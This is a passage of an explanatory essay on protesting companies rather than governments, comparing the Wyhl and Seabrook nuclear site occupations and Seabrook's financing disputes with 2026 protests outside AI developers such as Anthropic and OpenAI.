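# Protesting companies instead of governments: from the Seabrook occupations to the AI company protests

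## Why protest at a company, and how a company can be moved

Most protesters target governments, because legislators can change the law and need votes to keep their seats. Some movements instead target the private company whose work they oppose and try to change its conduct directly. In the 1970s and 1980s, opponents of nuclear power protested at electricity companies' building sites and outside the firms that financed and equipped them. Since 2023, opponents of advanced artificial intelligence have protested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best-known frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models. Economists call this approach "private politics", a term from David Baron's *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), which attributes an activist's influence over a firm to the possibility that the public will side with the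 activist.

On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people walked onto the construction site of a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and camped on a dirt parking lot. They had come with the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of citizens' groups that wanted to stop the plant for good. The next day police began carrying them to buses. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, written while 880 of the protesters were still in custody, reported 1,414 arrests.

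More than 100 people gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway from about noon and that police cleared it at about 2:30 p.m. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw at least four people in handcuffs, including a co-founder of Stop AI, a group that favours blockades. A police lieutenant told Pho that all four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some of the crowd wanted AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.

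### Who decided what

The Seabrook protesters were camping on land owned by an electric utility. American utilities like it were privately owned, but states set their prices. The utility decided to build a nuclear plant and ordered the reactors from a manufacturer such as General Electric or Westinghouse. After that, it needed other people's consent at almost every step.

Seabrook needed a construction permit and later an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. The commission issued the permit in 1976 despite the opposition of local towns, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*. A state public utility commission set the price of electricity and the return that the utility's owners could earn, so it had a large say in who would pay for the reactors. The utility also depended on lenders, because it had to raise the money for a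 plant years before it sold any of the power. The first estimate for Seabrook's two reactors, in 1972, was $973 million, according to the Sun Journal. The protesters knew about this dependence, and the souvenirs that the Clamshell Alliance has kept include a handbook for an action on Wall Street in October 1979 and a button from a March 1979 blockade of the reactor vessel's delivery.

An AI developer answers to fewer people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual structure. One special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. "Strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting stock. An outside investor who agreed with the protesters could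 sell their shares or complain, but could not outvote the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Outsiders have more leverage through a company's finances, though not right away. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, unlike a utility that depends on its next bond issue. But Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A developer with commitments that large needs its cloud suppliers to deliver and its customers and investors to keep paying.

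The company also depends on its staff, since few people know how to do the work. Legal constraints are weak by comparison. Congress has not created a counterpart of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, and a company can start training a new model without a construction permit. Officials who want to stop it must use some other power. Other developers' situations differ (Google DeepMind, for example, is part of a much larger company with its own profits to draw on), but fewer outsiders can block any of them than could block a utility.

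### What makes a company a different target

Protesters can put pressure on a government by threatening it at the next election, but a company has no voters. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), a study of American boycotts, King argues that a handful of senior managers make a corporation's decisions and that people who own no shares have few regular ways to reach them. A corporation's standing, unlike a state's, also depends on profit and share value, so King concludes that activists have reason to target profits.

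Companies can also leave. A utility cannot move a half-built reactor, but it can sell its share in one. An AI developer can rent another office or have its staff work from home for the day, which is a real weakness of protesting at its entrance. In a site occupation, people enter a construction site and stay there to stop the work, so they are at least physically in its way. Protesters at an AI company's office are often far from the data centres where it trains its models.

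A company's response to protest also depends on its competitors. An American utility of the 1970s normally had a monopoly in its territory, so it didn't lose customers to a competitor if it gave up a reactor. If an AI developer gives up a stronger model, a competitor may release one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own, but that other measures to slow AI development would have to bind the whole industry. A promise to stop if the other leading companies also stop is a conditional pause, which a utility with no rivals had no reason to offer.

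### Direct pressure and the ways round it

Direct pressure changes a company's conduct through the cost or embarrassment that a protest causes the company itself. Indirect pressure works by getting someone with power over the company to act. People in the same crowd expressed both ideas on 19 November. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of the people in the doorway, told Focal News that Anthropic was out of control and that protesters had to stop it by nonviolent action on the spot. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, said the next step was for governments to intervene.

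Regulators, legislators and courts are the most obvious people to move because they can forbid things, and many protests at companies are aimed at them. In October 2026, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco office as part of a walkout in 50 cities. They wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). Two months earlier, students had occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours. Wilkins (2026) counted 13 arrests in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

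Investors and lenders can make it harder or more expensive for a company to raise money. On the morning of Anthropic's share sale, another group of protesters tried to block the front door of the Nasdaq building in New York. According to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), they complained that pension funds would end up holding the shares, and that teachers and firefighters would bear the loss if the price collapsed. This argument is aimed at pension managers rather than Anthropic's engineers.

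Customers can quickly leave an AI company because its rivals sell similar products. A New Hampshire household could hardly leave its utility, and could only take a complaint about its bill to the state commission or the legislature. In the nuclear case, customers therefore had to press the company largely through its regulators. Employees can refuse to do the work, argue inside the company, or quit and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, one of the speakers outside Anthropic, had resigned as a researcher there two months earlier.

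The line between direct and indirect pressure blurs when a protest damages a company's image. King distinguishes market disruption, which interferes with how a company earns or uses money, from mediated disruption, which damages its image through third parties such as the press. A bad image harms a company only when someone acts on it, as when a customer cancels, a recruit goes elsewhere or an official opens an inquiry. Managers may give way because they expect such a reaction, so it helps to ask whose reaction they feared.

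### When a business gives in

The political scientist Joseph Luders has the most usable account of when a movement's targets concede. *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (Luders 2010) explains concessions more by the target's costs than by the movement's virtues. Its evidence comes from the American civil rights movement, including the sit-ins and boycotts at segregated shops.

In this theory, a target's response depends on two costs. The disruption cost is what the target loses if the protest continues, and the concession cost is what it loses by giving the protesters what they ask. Turner and De Fazio later tested the theory on Northern Ireland in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, which lays out its four predictions. A target gives in if the disruption cost is high and the concession cost is low, and resists if the disruption cost is low and the concession cost is high. If both are high,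 it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both are low, it does whatever is customary around it.

The sit-ins of 1960, in which students occupied Woolworth's segregated lunch counters, imposed a high disruption cost on the chain. Woolworth's estimated that its profits fell by half while they lasted, according to Stanford University's *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021). The company could serve black customers at the counters and still run its shops.

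In a hypothetical example with invented figures, the same protest is held at two different entrances. At each one, a crowd blocks the way for a month and costs the owner $300,000 in lost trade, guards and wasted working time.

| Target (invented) | Demand | Disruption cost | Concession cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes shop, profit $1 million a year | Stop selling fur | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| AI developer, sales $10 billion a year | Stop training stronger models | $300,000 | $2 billion |
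| The same AI developer | Publish a yearly safety report | $300,000 | $100,000 |

The shop drops fur and is $250,000 better off than if it had held out. The developer would have to give up $2 billion to save $300,000. Even a crowd a hundred times as large wouldn't change its decision, because the protest would have to cost it more than 6,600 times as much to match what it would lose by giving in. The companies' choices differ because the protesters object to one of the shop's many products but to the developer's whole business, not because the managers differ in character.

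The last row is there because Luders works out the costs separately for each demand. If the developer simply subtracts one cost from the other, it should publish the report. Under Luders's own scheme this is less certain, because both costs are trivial to a company of that size and it will probably do what its competitors do. Either way, the small demand has a chance of success that the large one lacks, and a movement that asks for a halt may get a published report instead.

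Indirect pressure can change how much a concession costs the company. Suppose that $1.5 billion of the developer's $2 billion loss is business that would go to rivals. A law that stops every developer at once removes that part, and the cost of conceding falls to $500 million. This is still far more than a blocked door would cost the company, but the company now has less reason to fight the law than to fight the protesters. For a utility with a half-finished reactor, the indirect pressure came through the state commission, which could make giving up cheap for the company by charging customers for the abandoned plant, or ruinous by making shareholders pay.

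Anthropic's actual position looks much like the second row. The protesters were asking it to ban recursive self-improvement. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, that is the core of the company's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Turner and De Fazio found that the theory failed for William Craig, the Northern Irish minister in charge of policing in 1968. Both of his costs were high, so under the theory he should have wavered. Instead he resisted the civil rights marchers throughout, lost his cabinet post over it and kept resisting. Turner and De Fazio conclude that ideology and emotion should be counted among the costs. It is hard to say whether that makes AI companies more or less likely to yield. In a filing quoted by Pho, Anthropic itself warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Managers who believe this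 might yield sooner than their company's finances would suggest, or they might be even more certain that they are the right people to build it.

Managers can also misjudge the cost of conceding. Business owners in the American South thought that segregation was profitable, and mostly defended it, but Wright shows in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* that they benefited greatly from desegregation. A company responds to what its managers believe a concession would cost, and a protest or a competitor's example may change that belief. Companies also plan their own moves, as activists do, and *Trouble in Store* criticizes scholars for too often treating them as passive targets. A company can hire guards, move a meeting online, or offer a token concession early.

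### Judging whether a protest worked

A campaign's success is hard to establish, but it helps to ask what the protesters demanded, what the company then did, who made it do so, and what would probably have happened without the campaign.

Judging whether a protest moved a company starts with what the protesters demanded, because companies often respond with something else. A company asked to halt its work may publish a safety report instead. The next step is to establish what the company built, cancelled, delayed or released, leaving aside statements of sympathy. Finding out who made it act then means looking for someone who had the power to refuse the company and did, such as a commission that rejected a price rise, a bank that stopped lending, or a group of engineers who would not sign. If the company changed course without any such refusal, direct pressure from the protesters becomes a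 plausible explanation.

Asking what would have happened without the protest weakens claims of success more than any other question does. When the 2,000 people walked onto the Seabrook site, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already halted construction, according to History.com's *This Day In History*. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the day of the blockade and closed at $97.17, a fall of about 13%, but investors were publicly pricing the whole company for the first time, and nothing connects the fall to the four arrests on Howard Street. The best check is usually a comparison with a utility that cancelled its reactor without an occupation, or with an AI developer that made the same promise without a picket.

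## Occupying the building site: Wyhl and Seabrook

The people who planned the Seabrook occupations were copying one that seemed to have worked. Engels (2003), in *Geschichte und Heimat*, notes that the Clamshell Alliance modeled its first occupation on the one at Wyhl, a village of about 2,700 people on the Rhine in the West German state of Baden-Württemberg. In February 1975 farmers and winegrowers walked onto the site of a future nuclear plant there, and opponents held it until November. The state government gave up the project eight years later and never built the plant. The American account in NH Radical History, whose author once worked for the alliance, simplifies this by saying that the farmers occupied the site until the plant was cancelled.

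### Nine months at Wyhl

The builder at Wyhl was a subsidiary of Badenwerk, the regional utility. The state owned part of Badenwerk, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, and Engels adds that the state's premier, Hans Filbinger, sat on its supervisory board. Pressure on the company was therefore also pressure on an elected government, unlike at Seabrook, where the utility was privately owned.

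That government had already backed down once. Badenwerk first wanted to build near Breisach, a town about 20 kilometres away. In 1972 the winegrowers there learned that steam from the cooling towers might form fog over their vineyards and spoil the grapes. Activists collected more than 60,000 signatures in four weeks, and about 500 growers and farmers drove their tractors slowly into town, as Milder recounts in *Lokaler Protest im Oberrheintal*. After a contentious hearing that October, the state's economics minister postponed the plan. The following July the government announced that the plant would go to Wyhl instead.

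The village owned the land, and in January 1975, 55% of its voters agreed to sell after the government warned that it would expropriate the site if they refused. The state then issued a first partial construction permit, and four neighbouring municipalities sued in the administrative court in Freiburg. Such a suit normally suspends a permit until the court rules, but the government used an exception that let building start at once. According to Nußbaum-Jacob's *Ein ungehorsamer Polizist schreibt Geschichte*, the court asked the company to wait while it considered whether to restore the suspension. The company refused, saying that every month of delay would cost it 6 million marks, and its workers felled the first trees on 17 February.

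The next morning about 300 local people, most of them women, stood where the trees were to be felled. Every machine had stopped within an hour, according to Stephen Milder's English account for the Environment & Society Portal. Police with dogs and water cannon cleared the site on 20 February and arrested 54 people. A rally on Sunday 23 February drew about 25,000 people (estimates run from 10,000 to 30,000), and part of the crowd got past the police and reoccupied the site. A week after the clearance, viewers across West Germany saw a camera crew's footage of police turning water cannon on middle-aged villagers.

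The government planned a second clearance within days. Hans Weide, a police officer who opposed the plant, was ordered to lead it. He refused on grounds of conscience, then secretly warned a local pastor. The pastor rang the regional bishop, the bishop rang Filbinger at home, and Filbinger postponed the operation. Rohrmoser, in *Performative Formen des Protests*, attributes the failure of the second clearance to Weide's refusal alone. Nußbaum-Jacob's account suggests that the bishop's call mattered more, because another officer was going to take over the command. Either way, the occupiers kept the site because the government did not use the force it had ready.

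The occupiers at Wyhl dug a well and built a kitchen and a round wooden hall with room for about 600 people, where experts gave lectures. About 150 people kept watch each night. Numbers fell after some weeks, but Rohrmoser dates the end of the occupation to November 1975, when talks with the state government began.

### Who stopped the German reactor

In March 1975, about a month after the first occupation, the Freiburg court ordered a provisional halt to the building work. (The Global Nonviolent Action Database credits the state government with this, but Engels names the court, as does *Wenn ein Kernkraftwerk schlechtes Wetter macht* in the state archive's magazine, Archivnachrichten.) From then on, the company would have had to stop even without the occupiers. The occupation alone therefore held up the work for a few weeks in February and March, when the company was trying to build before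 the judges had decided, and perhaps for some weeks in the autumn. In October a higher court in Mannheim dismissed a suit by several municipalities, but the opponents still occupied the site, and the government could either clear it by force or talk to them.

In the Offenburg agreement of 31 January 1976, the state and the company promised to drop all proceedings against the Wyhl occupiers, suspend construction and commission more expert reports, according to Archivnachrichten's *Ein Meilenstein der Umweltbewegung* (2024). In return, the citizens' groups gave up illegal actions such as site occupations and agreed to continue their fight in the courts. The most the occupation won directly was a temporary halt to construction.

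The courts then delayed the project for years. In March 1977 the Freiburg court ruled the permit unlawful because the design lacked protection against a bursting reactor vessel. When the Mannheim court reversed that ruling in 1982, about 30,000 people demonstrated against the decision. But late in 1983 a new premier, Lothar Späth, unexpectedly announced that the state would not need the plant before 1993. According to Rohrmoser, Späth's reasons were slow growth in electricity use and imports of power from France. The federal administrative court dismissed the remaining suits in 1985, so the company could lawfully have built the plant. After the Chernobyl disaster a few months later, the state government concluded that it could not push the plant through politically. It formally ended the project in 1994.

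Engels thinks the delay after the 1977 ruling held Wyhl up until the whole German nuclear programme began to falter. On this account, the courts caused most of the delay, and the electricity market was much of the reason the plant was finally abandoned. The occupation kept the company from building during the weeks when nobody else was stopping it, and then brought the government into negotiations. In Luders's terms, the disruption cost was about 54 million marks over nine months if the company's own figure is right, though the company had reason to exaggerate, and the court's order would have caused much of the loss anyway. The concession cost was a power station that the government believed it needed. By 1983 the government no longer believed this, so it had little to lose by giving up the plant.

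In September 1974 many of the same people had occupied a site across the Rhine at Marckolsheim, in Alsace, where a German chemical company wanted to build a lead works. On 25 February 1975 the French government forbade the company to build it. No long court case or fall in demand came in between, so this result is easier to credit to the occupation than the one at Wyhl, although it was still a government that stopped the company.

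Visitors came to Wyhl from all over western Europe and went home wanting to occupy sites of their own. Milder argues that most of them had missed how long the preparation took. Opponents on the upper Rhine had been organising village by village, in pubs and parish halls, for more than four years before anyone sat down in front of a machine. The police had also learned from Wyhl, and protesters who tried to occupy sites at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany ended up in pitched battles with them.

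### Seabrook: 18, then 180, then 1,414

Seabrook's opponents had also tried the ordinary routes first. Several local groups had fought the plant since soon after it was proposed in 1969, and a resident of nearby Hampton had intervened in the licensing process with information about an earthquake fault. In the early spring of 1976, several coastal towns, including Seabrook, voted at their annual town meetings to reject the plant. Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action*, the movement's own history, says voters feared for the clam flats and fisheries, and some thought the utility too small for such an expensive project. The votes had no force, and the company and the state went ahead. A federal licensing board approved the construction permit on 29 June 1976.

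Opponents founded the Clamshell Alliance within three weeks. (The alliance gives the date as 18 July, The Harvard Crimson as 13 July.) Its members opposed all nuclear plants and planned to occupy the Seabrook site, with each occupation ten times the size of the one before. Guy Chichester, a carpenter and co-founder, said publicly, "If they arrest 20, we'll come back with 200."

On 1 August 1976, 18 people walked down the railway tracks onto the site. All of them lived in New Hampshire, because the alliance wanted its first arrests to be local. Some carried saplings to replant the salt marsh that the utility had begun to bulldoze. They refused to leave, went limp when police arrested them, and spent the night in jail. Three weeks later 180 people from around New England did the same. Newspapers reported 179 arrests. According to rumour, the police had declined to detain the other protester,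 a minor.

The alliance spent eight months recruiting and training people for the third occupation. On 30 April 1977 its members entered through the main gate, across the marsh and by sea, in boats piloted by local lobstermen. Police from several states watched and did not block them. The occupiers had expected to be arrested immediately, but instead they put up tents, dug latrines and held meetings. The next day Governor Meldrim Thomson, a vocal supporter of the plant, flew in by helicopter and told them they were trespassing, according to Time's *The Siege of Seabrook*. Police gave them about an hour to leave, then began making the 1,414 arrests. The third occupation was about eight times as large as the second by number of arrests, and ten times as large by the alliance's count of 1,800 occupiers. The alliance's count was higher because hundreds of people had gone back to their jobs before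 they could be arrested.

Most of those arrested refused to pay bail of up to $500. The state lacked the jail space for them, so it held them in five National Guard armories and several county jails. About half eventually paid or accepted release on a promise to appear in court. More than 500 were still in custody 13 days later, when the state released them all without bail.

The two weeks in the armories probably did more for the alliance than the night in the car park. In Science for the People's *Fighting Nukes at Seabrook*, participants recalled that they had expected to be home by Monday but stayed even though their jobs suffered, partly because the daily news reports showed them succeeding. They held workshops, argued about nuclear power with their guards and got to know people from other states who wanted to do the same at home. NH Radical History thinks that Thomson's handling of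 the protests contributed to their success. That seems right, since there would have been only one day of news if police had driven the 1,414 people to the edge of town and released them.

New Hampshire had to pay to feed and guard hundreds of prisoners for two weeks, while the utility, which the occupiers had come to stop, lost very little. When protesters occupy a site, the cost of the disruption can fall on whoever has to remove them, which helps explain why the next offer to the alliance came from the state and not from the company.

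### How the alliance worked

Nobody could join an occupation without training. Two teachers from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, designed the course, and veterans of the August 1976 occupations taught it in pairs, one man and one woman. The Harvard Crimson described sessions of about five hours for 15 to 20 people, with discussions, role plays and songs. Trainees learned how to stay calm in front of the police. The alliance hoped that if protesters talked politely to police, construction workers and neighbours, those groups would be harder to turn against them.

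Each class then became an affinity group, the basic unit of the occupation. The group carried its own food, shelter and medical supplies for up to four days and had a supporter outside who could bring more or find a lawyer. This let 2,000 people camp on a dirt lot without a central kitchen or chain of command. It also made the occupiers harder to divide after arrest. In August 1976, those from New Hampshire had refused release without bail unless those from other states were offered the same terms. Participants called this practice bail solidarity.

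The alliance made its decisions by consensus, another Quaker practice. Instead of voting, members discussed a proposal until they had dealt with everyone's concerns. Representatives of the local groups carried proposals back and forth between their members and a Coordinating Committee, which often sat for hours in a circle on the office floor. People who had agreed to a plan this way tended to stick to it, but the method was slow, and a determined minority could hold up a decision indefinitely.

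The alliance was also deliberately open. Before the 1977 occupation it gave the state police its plans, except for the exact routes and the farms where people would camp the night before. This undercut Thomson's claim that the alliance had secret and violent intentions, but it also made the alliance easy to watch. In the spring of 1978 members learned that state police were photographing people at committee meetings and, according to the alliance's history, that the utility was tapping some activists' home phones.

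### The fence and the legal rally

The alliance set its fourth occupation for 24 June 1978 and aimed for 18,000 people. By then construction was under way behind tall fences. In 1977 the occupiers had walked in, so they had not needed to decide whether cutting a fence counted as violence.

Those who wanted to cut the fence cited Wyhl, where they believed the Germans had stopped work. They argued that an occupation that stayed outside the fence could not do the same. Their opponents pointed to the alliance's informal rule against damaging property, which was meant to avoid provoking the police and to keep the support of people who lived nearby. As a compromise, the committee in charge of the occupation proposed letting groups cut the fence if they wanted to. Others objected that people who had trained for a peaceful sit-in would find themselves in a different kind of protest. The alliance's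 discipline had won it a great deal of sympathy but had not yet stopped any work for long.

A few weeks before the planned occupation, the state's attorney general, Tom Rath, offered the alliance a lawful rally on the site if everyone left afterwards. According to the alliance's history, Rath timed the offer with its divisions and slow decisions in mind. The Coordinating Committee sent people around New England to ask the local groups, and heard strong support for going ahead with the occupation. The committee answered Rath with a list of conditions, including an immediate end to construction, which the state and the press took as a refusal.

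Several neighbours who had offered their land for camping then began to withdraw, fearing violence from the police, the occupiers or both. According to NH Radical History, some had also received threats of retaliation. Without that land, thousands of people from as far away as Vancouver would have had nowhere to gather. The committee accepted Rath's offer as an emergency decision, without going back to the local groups, because it had little time and doubted that they would ever agree.

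About 20,000 people came to the rally, more than the alliance had hoped to bring to the occupation. Many were local residents who would never have joined an illegal protest. On the same day, about 1,000 people attended the governor's pro-nuclear clambake in Concord. Judged by attendance, the rally held under Rath's offer was the alliance's biggest success. But the state had given up little, only the use of some land for a weekend, and had avoided the mass arrest it most wanted to prevent. A few days later, a sit-in at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in Washington, which was considering a challenge to Seabrook's cooling system, drew hundreds of people rather than the thousands the organisers had hoped for.

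The alliance never recovered from how its committee had made the decision. Dissidents formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they called for an occupation that would go through the fence. A congress of the alliance did not approve the plan, and the plan's supporters, many of them from the Boston area, set up the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook.

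### Through the fence, 1979 and 1980

In October 1979, the coalition tried to take the site by force of numbers. Its spokesman, Edgar Bittone, promised in The Harvard Crimson's *Seabrook Protesters Prepare at Site* (1979) that members would cut the fences but do no other damage. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people came, fewer than a seventh of the number the alliance had planned for in 1978. Police used tear gas, Mace, clubs and fire hoses. An eyewitness in The Harvard Crimson's *A Weekend at Seabrook* (1979) described a water cannon with too little pressure to do much, and demonstrators who retreated to high ground and held meetings while waiting for the tide to come in. Some got through the fence but could not stay.

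McKibben (1979), in *Seabrook Protest*, called the result a victory of sorts, because television had shown police using dogs and clubs on people who did not hit back. After seeing the evening news, several members of a group formed to oppose the coalition's tactics carried their sleeping bags over to the coalition's camp. According to NH Radical History, however, the state came off better this time than the demonstrators, who had wooden shields, bolt-cutters and grappling hooks. That account comes from a member of the organisation that the coalition had left, so it is hardly neutral. But McKibben was writing only days after the event, and the next attempt fits NH Radical History's version better.

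The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear coalition set for fresh assault on Seabrook* reported that the coalition expected 57 groups for that attempt, over the Memorial Day weekend of May 1980, and that the new governor, Hugh Gallen, had declared a civil emergency in advance. About 1,500 people turned up on the first day and fewer on each day after. Police arrested about 40 of them, compared with more than 1,400 people three years earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest* estimated that keeping the protesters out had cost as much as $750,000, though the state had authorised $177,000. It judged the action a failure by its own stated goals of taking down fences, occupying the site and halting construction.

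### Did the occupations achieve anything?

Neither the alliance's history nor the newspaper reports record how many working days the Seabrook occupations stopped, but there can't have been many. Police removed the occupiers of August 1976 on the day they arrived. The 1977 occupiers camped outside the fenced compound when federal regulators had already halted construction. McKibben's remark that building had "begun again" after the October 1979 attempt suggests a pause of a few days at most, and the 1980 attempt fell on a holiday weekend. Several thousand people at Seabrook probably stopped work for less than a week in total over four years, whereas 300 people at Wyhl shut down every machine in an hour and their successors kept the site for nine months. One of Seabrook's two reactors went into operation in 1990.

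The difference came from where the occupiers lived and whom they faced, not from the size of the crowd. People from the Wyhl area could go home to milk the cows and come back the next night, and they could embarrass an elected premier who was also on the company's board. Most of the Seabrook occupiers came from elsewhere and needed local landowners to put them up. They also faced a governor who was willing to arrest them all, and later a fence.

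The case for the occupations rests on what happened elsewhere. Tom Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the newspaper in The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* that the Clamshell Alliance "really nationalized consciousness about nuclear power" and that its influence on policy-makers mattered. Wellock works for the agency that licensed the plant, so he had no obvious reason to flatter its opponents. The spread of the method is also easy to document. Within a few years there was an Abalone Alliance in California, a Shad Alliance in New York, and a Crabshell, a Palmetto, a Sunflower and a Paddlewheel alliance besides, with the same affinity groups and the same training. (Their occupations ended very differently, as at Shoreham on Long Island and Diablo Canyon in California.)

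It is harder to show that the protests stopped reactors. Rick Golden of the coalition conceded in 1980 that it had failed to take the site, but thought it had taken "another giant step" towards a direct action movement. Eric Ferscht, who worked for an anti-nuclear information service in Washington, doubted that the action would have much influence on the country's 1,000 or so anti-nuclear groups. He thought accidents, and the magazine articles that followed them, changed far more minds. The Three Mile Island accident came less than two years after the mass arrests, and no one can fully separate its effect from theirs. The journalist Abel also lists weaker demand for electricity, higher interest rates and tighter safety rules among the pressures on nuclear plants in those years. The occupations of 1976 and 1977 most likely gave people in other states a reason and a way to organise, so a movement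 already existed when the accident happened. There is much less reason to credit the attempts of 1979 and 1980 with this effect, because similar alliances already existed and the crowds were shrinking.

In March 1980, two months before the last attempt to breach the fence, high interest rates forced the utility to lay off 2,500 construction workers at Seabrook. A spokesman admitted to The Christian Science Monitor that the company was more concerned with financing the plant than with demonstrations.

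## Who would pay for Seabrook: customers, towns and lenders

Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), which led the Seabrook project, was the largest utility in the state but still too small for the project. In 1980 it had revenue of about $351 million and expected the plant to cost $3.2 billion. Its share of the cost, by then a little over a third, was more than three years' revenue.

*Seabrook*, Bupp's (1985) history of the project's finances, finds nothing surprising in the original decision to build the plant. PSNH's staff expected demand for electricity to grow by 7% a year through the 1970s, fast enough to double in about ten years, and hardly anyone disagreed. PSNH would own half of the plant, so it had to find some $450 million, a large sum for a company of its size but within its means.

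### How customers pay for an unfinished plant

The state commission set prices to cover a utility's operating expenses and a return on its "rate base", the property it was using to serve the public. A half-built reactor does not yet serve the public, but the company already owes interest every year on the money it borrowed to build it. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *In re Public Service Company of New Hampshire* (1984) describes two ways of dealing with that cost.

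Traditionally, the company paid the interest during construction out of other earnings or new borrowing and kept a running total, which accountants call an allowance for funds used during construction. When the plant opened, this total and the cost of building went into the rate base, and customers began paying for both. The alternative was a charge for construction work in progress (CWIP), in which the commission put the unfinished plant into the rate base and customers paid its financing costs during construction.

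Suppose a company has borrowed $1,000 million at 12% for a plant that will open in five years. If nobody pays the interest, the debt grows to $1,120 million after one year, $1,254 million after two and about $1,760 million after five. With CWIP, customers pay $120 million a year, or $600 million in all, and the debt is still $1,000 million on opening day. Later bills are therefore lower, and PSNH argued that the charge would save money. But customers pay the $600 million before the plant runs, and it may never run.

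Delay is expensive for the same reason. A sixth year without payments would add another $211 million in interest, even if the builders did no work. The interest rate matters just as much. In 1987 the commission put PSNH's cost of debt at 15.28%, and at that rate a debt of $1,000 million more than doubles in five years.

### Delay in the hearing rooms

The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, founded by residents of Hampton and Hampton Falls in 1969, opposed the plant's cooling system. PSNH wanted to draw in more than a billion gallons of seawater a day through a tunnel and return it about 40 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which the league argued would endanger shellfish. The regional head of the Environmental Protection Agency approved the tunnels in 1975 but reversed the decision in November 1976 after the league and others appealed. Early in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew the construction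 permit, so work had already stopped when the Clamshell Alliance's 2,000 occupiers arrived.

The agency's national director overruled the regional office that June, and building restarted in August. In February 1978 a federal court found that the director had relied on evidence the league had no chance to cross-examine. The commission withdrew the permit again on 21 July, and 1,800 workers lost their jobs, according to the Lane Memorial Library's *Chapter 18*, a history of Hampton. They were out of work for only about three weeks, because the director approved the tunnels a second time.

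Bupp blames this dispute for much of the rise in the plant's estimated cost, but the dates support only part of that claim. The estimate had already reached $2 billion in 1976, before either stoppage, and was about $2.5 billion in 1978. Bupp also notes that the company's early figures were optimistic targets, not real estimates, so some of the increase simply corrected figures that had been too low. Still, the league had used a lawyer and expert witnesses to stop the work for months, far longer than any crowd at Seabrook did.

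### Whip CWIP

On 25 May 1978 the state commission allowed PSNH to charge customers for $111 million of unfinished construction, including Seabrook. (This date follows the state supreme court, which cites the order itself; Bupp dates the charge to 1977.) A consumers' council challenged the charge in court and lost. Legislators had been trying to ban such charges since 1977, and Governor Thomson had vetoed one of their bills.

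Jeff Brummer, a founder of the Clamshell Alliance, worked to make the charge the main issue in that autumn's election for governor. Thomson's Democratic opponent, Hugh Gallen, took it up, with bumper stickers that read "Whip CWIP — Vote Gallen". On 7 November Gallen won by 133,133 votes to 122,464, according to the New Hampshire Manual's *General Election, 1978*.

The Valley News says Gallen won because he turned Thomson's support for CWIP into a liability and because voters were tired of Thomson. Nobody can say how many votes each factor was worth, but the result would have changed if two voters in a hundred had switched. The National Governors Association instead credits Gallen's win to a split among Republicans, which is a weaker explanation. Wesley Powell, a former governor who had lost the primary to Thomson, ran as an independent and took 12,349 votes, more than the winning margin of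 10,669, according to Wikipedia's *1978 New Hampshire gubernatorial election*. But if Powell's voters had all chosen between the other two, Thomson would have needed 93% of them to win, which was unlikely among people who had just voted for his rival.

Gallen signed a ban on the charge that took effect on 7 May 1979. Customers had paid the charge lawfully for less than a year, and the commission later made PSNH refund what it had collected after the ban took effect. Legislators knew that the ban could leave utilities short of cash and would make a successful plant more expensive in the end, but they chose to put the risk of failure on investors instead of customers.

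Opponents of the plant had campaigned for this law, but according to the Hampton history, it passed mainly because customers objected to paying for something that might never be finished. That is probably right, and it helps explain the campaign's success, because people who would never have joined an occupation, or who had no view on reactors, could still vote against higher electricity bills.

### Selling shares to the towns

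PSNH decided it could no longer afford half the plant. In March 1979 it looked for buyers, and the Massachusetts Municipal Wholesale Electric Company (MMWEC), which bought power for 31 town-owned utilities, offered to take another 14%. The accident at Three Mile Island followed, and in October MMWEC cut its offer to 6%.

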